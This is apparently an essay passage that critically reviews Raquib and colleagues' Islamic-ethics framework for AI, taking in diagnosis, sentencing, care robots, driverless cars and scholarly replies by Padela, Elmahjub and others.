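Raquib and her co-authors begin by arguing that developers and regulators ask how to make an AI system accurate or safe, but seldom ask why anyone wants it. They think AI has become what the American critic Neil Postman called "mythic", meaning that people accept it as it is and no longer think of changing or refusing it. If an application offers convenience, Raquib and her co-authors want its makers to explain what the convenience is for. They also think some difficulties are worth keeping, because people develop character by coping with loss, pain and time alone.

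One of their examples is software that finds heart abnormalities in a fetus. It could allow early treatment and save the baby, but it also gives the parents a new decision. If they decline to use it and the baby dies, they may wonder whether they caused the death. Raquib and her co-authors admit that earlier technologies raised such questions, but say that AI intensifies them. The example shows that a useful system can change what people blame themselves for, but it is a poor reason to refuse the software, since few parents would choose to lose a child to a treatable defect to be spared the decision.

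Raquib and her co-authors next criticise consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong according to its results. Anyone who judges an AI system this way has to know what counts as a good result, and even utilitarians disagree about that. Whoever does the calculation brings their own biases to it. A widely used technology also changes the values by which people would later judge it, so nobody can add up all its effects in advance. They argue that by the time the damage from personalised news feeds and fabricated videos was plain, it was too late to undo.

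This is a good argument for caution, but it applies to their own framework too. To decide whether a system will damage life or intellect, someone still has to predict what it will do. Much of their case against AI also rests on results, such as biased risk scores, lost jobs and the carbon emitted in training large models. The objectives of the Sharia add a fixed standard for judging results, which helps people who disagree about what is good but does not help anyone predict those results.

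They make a related objection to value alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that act on human values. Researchers may discover what a person or a community prefers, but people can prefer things that are bad for them or unjust to others. A video feed that shows people what they like to watch is aligned with their preferences, and Raquib's article with Zubair on social media is largely about why satisfying those preferences isn't enough.

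Raquib and her co-authors turn instead to virtue ethics, mainly to Shannon Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues*. Vallor lists twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control and humility, which she thinks people need to live well with new technology. Raquib and her co-authors say that Vallor's approach moves in the right direction but lacks an account of human nature. They also think she neglects how consumer capitalism makes the virtues harder to acquire.

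Their own framework combines the two approaches. The objectives give a society shared ends, and the virtues enable its members to pursue them. They argue that virtues alone are too individual to shape AI policy, but that people without them would not understand the policy well enough to act on it. They place Vallor's virtues under *tazkiya*, the purification of the self, which they treat as part of the objective of religion. In her 2020 article on sustainability, Raquib had called tazkiya the ultimate objective of the whole Sharia.

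Vallor's pluralism is again a possible answer, since people who disagree about human nature can still agree that honesty matters. Raquib and her co-authors also need this kind of agreement, since they conclude that what the religious and ethical traditions have in common could become the template for a universal standard for AI. Yet they set aside the question of what makes a life good, because they rely on revealed sources for the answer. That may satisfy a Muslim reader, but a Buddhist engineer would have no reason to prefer their framework to Vallor's.

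### Diagnosis, sentencing and care

Medical diagnosis is their clearest example of how to apply the ranks of human good to AI. A program that diagnoses disease faster than a doctor improves the process of saving lives, so they class its speed as an enhancement. Life itself is an essential, and a wrong diagnosis can kill. They conclude that hospitals should avoid using AI merely to increase efficiency if it puts lives at significantly greater risk than a human doctor would.

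This rule is sensible and less hostile to AI than the rest of the paper. Under it, a program that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor would serve the essential, and the hospital would have a reason to adopt it. The rule is harder to apply where there is no doctor to compare the program with. In a rural district without a radiologist, a program slightly worse than a good radiologist may still save many people who would otherwise get no diagnosis.

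Raquib and her co-authors apply a second principle, blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*), to criminal sentencing. This principle forbids something otherwise allowed because it leads to harm. Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The paper cites an analysis of one such system, COMPAS, which found that it labelled many black defendants high-risk when other defendants had similar or worse records. A wrong score could contribute to a wrong sentence and so damage a person's life, and protecting life is one of the five objectives. Raquib and her co-authors conclude that the principle would prohibit such a system.

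They do not make the comparison here that they made in medicine. Judges who don't use scores also pass wrong sentences, and some are prejudiced. If the possibility of a ruined life is enough to rule out the score, it seems to rule out the judge too. The case against COMPAS is strong if the score makes sentences less just than they would otherwise be, but that has to be shown. Elsewhere they state the rule more strictly and say that a benefit to one person is prohibited if it has even a probability of harming others, which taken literally would forbid people to drive to work.

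Raquib discussed a third case, care robots, on the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab podcast. The robots' makers promote them as more efficient than human carers, but she objected that a robot has no conscious compassion. She based this objection on *fitrah*, in which she includes the need for company, and said this need is why God places people in families. Her argument partly supplies the account of human nature that, according to the paper, is missing in Vallor.

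Raquib and her co-authors also ask what kind of society would need automated care in the first place. They expect that many applications meant to replace human services would be unnecessary in a community of virtuous people. This may be true, but it does little for an old man whose children live abroad and who needs someone to lift him out of bed this evening. A robot also doesn't have to replace compassion. If it did the lifting, a nurse might have more time to sit and talk, although a hospital could just as easily employ fewer nurses.

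The podcast's host asked for one or two practical lessons for companies. Raquib said she would be happy to help, but that advising a firm on a single technology would not work, because its designers first need to decide what sort of individuals, families and communities they want. The manufacturer of the care robot, for example, can make it gentler but cannot do much about the reasons a patient has no visitors. Still, the manufacturer has to decide whether to build the robot, and she leaves that decision to people who have probably thought about it less than she has. When the host asked what made her hopeful, she laughed and said it was "the disaster that we are experiencing right now". She thought people would give up their naive optimism about technology only when the harm became serious.

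### Driverless cars

The dispute about driverless cars began in the 2021 WIRED UK article in which Raquib questioned the value of a longer life. Qadir objected to the forced choice that dominates discussion of these cars, in which a car that cannot avoid a crash must hit one person or another. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who had also answered Raquib on hospital rationing, replied by pointing to road deaths.

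Both have a point. The forced choice is rare, and people who focus on it may never ask whether a city needs driverless cars or would do better with buses. But if the cars crash less often than human drivers, each year of delay means more deaths, whether or not philosophers have solved the puzzle. The puzzle also remains, because a car that cannot stop in time will still do something, and its programmers will have influenced what it does.

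Qadir later took up the forced choice himself in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (Elmahjub and Qadir, 2023), which used the concept of *maslaha*, or human good, to assess what a car should do when a crash is imminent. They found two distinct positions in the works of classical jurists, so a programmer who wanted the Islamic answer would still have to choose between them. Roughly speaking, one is close to an ethics of duty and might forbid a car to sacrifice one person for others, while the other is close to consequentialism and would let it save the larger number of people.

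In the 2022 paper, Raquib, Qadir and their co-authors argue instead that nobody knows for certain whether driverless cars will cause more or fewer accidents. They add that preventing accidents is not the only goal, because society also needs drivers to learn responsibility and empathy. Without this moral training, automated cars may prevent deaths on the road but not the deaths that the same people cause elsewhere through rage or intemperance.

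The evidence on safety is now much better. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its cars with human drivers and found that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure people. The comparison is the company's own, and the cars still make mistakes, some of which have led Waymo to recall their software more than once. The comparison also doesn't show whether they would do as well in Karachi's traffic. But on the streets where Waymo operates, it is no longer reasonable to say that nobody knows whether its cars or human drivers are safer.

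These findings address the first part of the paper's argument but not its claim about moral training. However, if human drivers injure more people, keeping them at the wheel for the good of their characters puts an essential at risk. The rule for diagnosis, which is to use whichever of the doctor and the machine is safer, would then support using the self-driving car. So would the Lahore participants' view that known benefits take priority over supposed harms. Raquib and her co-authors offer no evidence that driving makes people more patient, and a society that uses self-driving cars could still teach empathy in homes and schools.

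### Who ranks the goods

In all these cases, someone has to decide which goods are essential. Aasim Padela, an emergency physician and bioethicist, had already raised this problem for medicine in *Using the Maqāṣid al-Sharīʿah to Furnish an Islamic Bioethics* (2019), a reply to scholars who wanted to judge biotechnology by the objectives. He did not discuss Raquib, but her method is similar enough for most of his criticisms to apply to it.

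Padela points out that scholars disagree about how to identify the objectives and which ones are essential. The fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi derived five from scripture, while the contemporary scholar Gamal Eldin Attia lists twenty-four, divided among the individual, the family, the Muslim community and humanity. Al-Shatibi held that science could identify only secondary objectives, but Attia gives it a part in defining the essential ones. Padela calls Attia's approach "conceptual extension", and Raquib's additions of compassion and community look closest to it. Padela warns that once people redefine the objectives to suit modern conditions, it becomes less clear what makes the result Islamic.

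He also describes a case in which essentials conflict. A treatment would save a patient's life but leave the patient too brain-damaged to worship, and it would cost the family all its savings. If life comes first, the family ought to pay for the treatment, or at least Islamic ethics should approve of their doing so. Yet Muslim jurists have allowed doctors to withhold or withdraw life support from such patients, and they generally do not consider it obligatory to seek treatment. Al-Shatibi himself put religion above life. The three ranks cannot settle the case, because life, religion, intellect and property are all essentials and the paper does not rank them against each other.

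Raquib and her co-authors offer a partial reply. They acknowledge that Raquib proposed the contents of each objective herself and that scholars have not agreed on the list. They say that the objectives' ranks vary with circumstances, and they follow Jasser Auda in holding that nobody should consider one objective apart from the others. They argue that when scholars disagree, Muslims can return to scripture and build a consensus, since they all accept its authority. But scholars who disagree about the objectives have usually read the same scripture and disagree about how to reason from it. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim, in its introduction, that Islam has a strong consensus on what well-being is.

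The foreword to Padela's *Maqasid al-Shariah and Biomedicine* (2024) summarises his complaint that some scholars treat the objectives of the Shariah as simple principles, while others set them beside Western bioethics and end up with a disjointed mixture. Raquib and her co-authors risk the second problem when they fit Vallor's virtues into an Islamic scheme. They at least explain that the objectives govern the virtues by setting the ends the virtues serve.

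In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), Ezieddin Elmahjub, a legal scholar at Qatar University, defines *maslaha* as a state of affairs in harmony with God's will and says that two readings of it coexist. A reading based on welfare would support building AI infrastructure to maximise utility. Under the other reading, which is based on duty, calculations of utility cannot be the only measure of value. Elmahjub thinks Islamic jurisprudence leaves room for both, and he wants ethical standards for AI to be pluralist as well.

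Raquib responded in the same journal with a six-page article, *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023). Elmahjub thanked her in his reply, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, and grouped her challenges under four headings: the meaning of maslaha, the interdisciplinary understanding of AI, how he represented standard Islamic values, and his use of jurisprudence to assess technologies. The first is probably the most important, because if maslaha can mean utility, a Muslim developer can defend a product by its measurable benefits, the kind of justification Raquib has opposed since her book.

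Setia (2016) shared her worry, complaining in *Freeing Maqāṣid and Maṣlaḥa from Surreptitious Utilitarianism* that current writing had largely confused maslaha with secular utility and Western values such as progress. Elmahjub's definition partly protects him from this charge, because it ties human good to God's will. His pluralism also describes the tradition more accurately, because its jurists do differ. Its practical drawback is that it permits opposite conclusions about the same machine without resolving the disagreement.

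Raquib and her co-authors give engineers somewhat more direction, but still not enough. They complain that developers have no complete tool for testing whether a project is ethical, and that most published guidelines stop at abstract principles. An existing scheme by Jessica Morley and colleagues matches ethical tools to the stages of an AI project. Raquib and her co-authors suggest adding the three ranks of human good at each stage, but they do not build the combined version.

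An engineer might, for example, have to set the threshold for an alarm that warns nurses of a dangerous infection. A low threshold catches more cases but produces so many false alarms that tired nurses may start to ignore them, while a high one misses patients. Because life is at stake either way, the engineer cannot use the ranks to choose the threshold and has to rely on data from the hospital. The framework is more useful earlier, when the hospital is deciding whether it needs an alarm or more nurses.

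### Later use of the paper

Writers on Islam and AI still cite the 2022 paper, though usually in passing. Fahm lists it in the references of *Exploring The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from An Islamic Ethical Perspective*. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) has one sentence that appears to refer to it, which describes an Islamic virtue-based approach as putting honesty, responsibility and fairness into algorithms to shape a system's moral character. If the sentence does refer to the 2022 paper, this is a misreading, because Raquib and her co-authors wanted to cultivate virtue in designers, policymakers and users. They thought that better algorithms alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

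Qadir has moved towards testing AI systems directly. With Elmahjub and others he produced *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures language models' knowledge of Islamic law and their reasoning about it across 1,200 years of differing legal traditions. They found that models invent material and accept false premises, and they see this as strong support for having qualified scholars check whatever AI produces on religious matters. They also report that religious authorities in several jurisdictions want independent reasoning and rulings to remain with human scholars. This partly answers the question of who should rank the goods, but not which scholars to follow when they differ.

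In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) offer another framework, which uses *fiqh*, the jurists' detailed reasoning about law, to guide how people develop and use AI. Raquib had deliberately moved away from rulings on particular acts towards a general theory of ends. A developer who wants to know whether a product is permissible may find the legal approach easier to use, even if it is less likely to lead them to ask why anyone wants the product.

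Elmahjub's reply, the most substantial response to Raquib's thinking on AI, addresses her 2023 commentary rather than the 2022 paper. Her profile at the Institute of Business Administration, Karachi, lists no publications after December 2021 and omits both works, so it may omit others. A web search found no publications or talks by her after the commentary.
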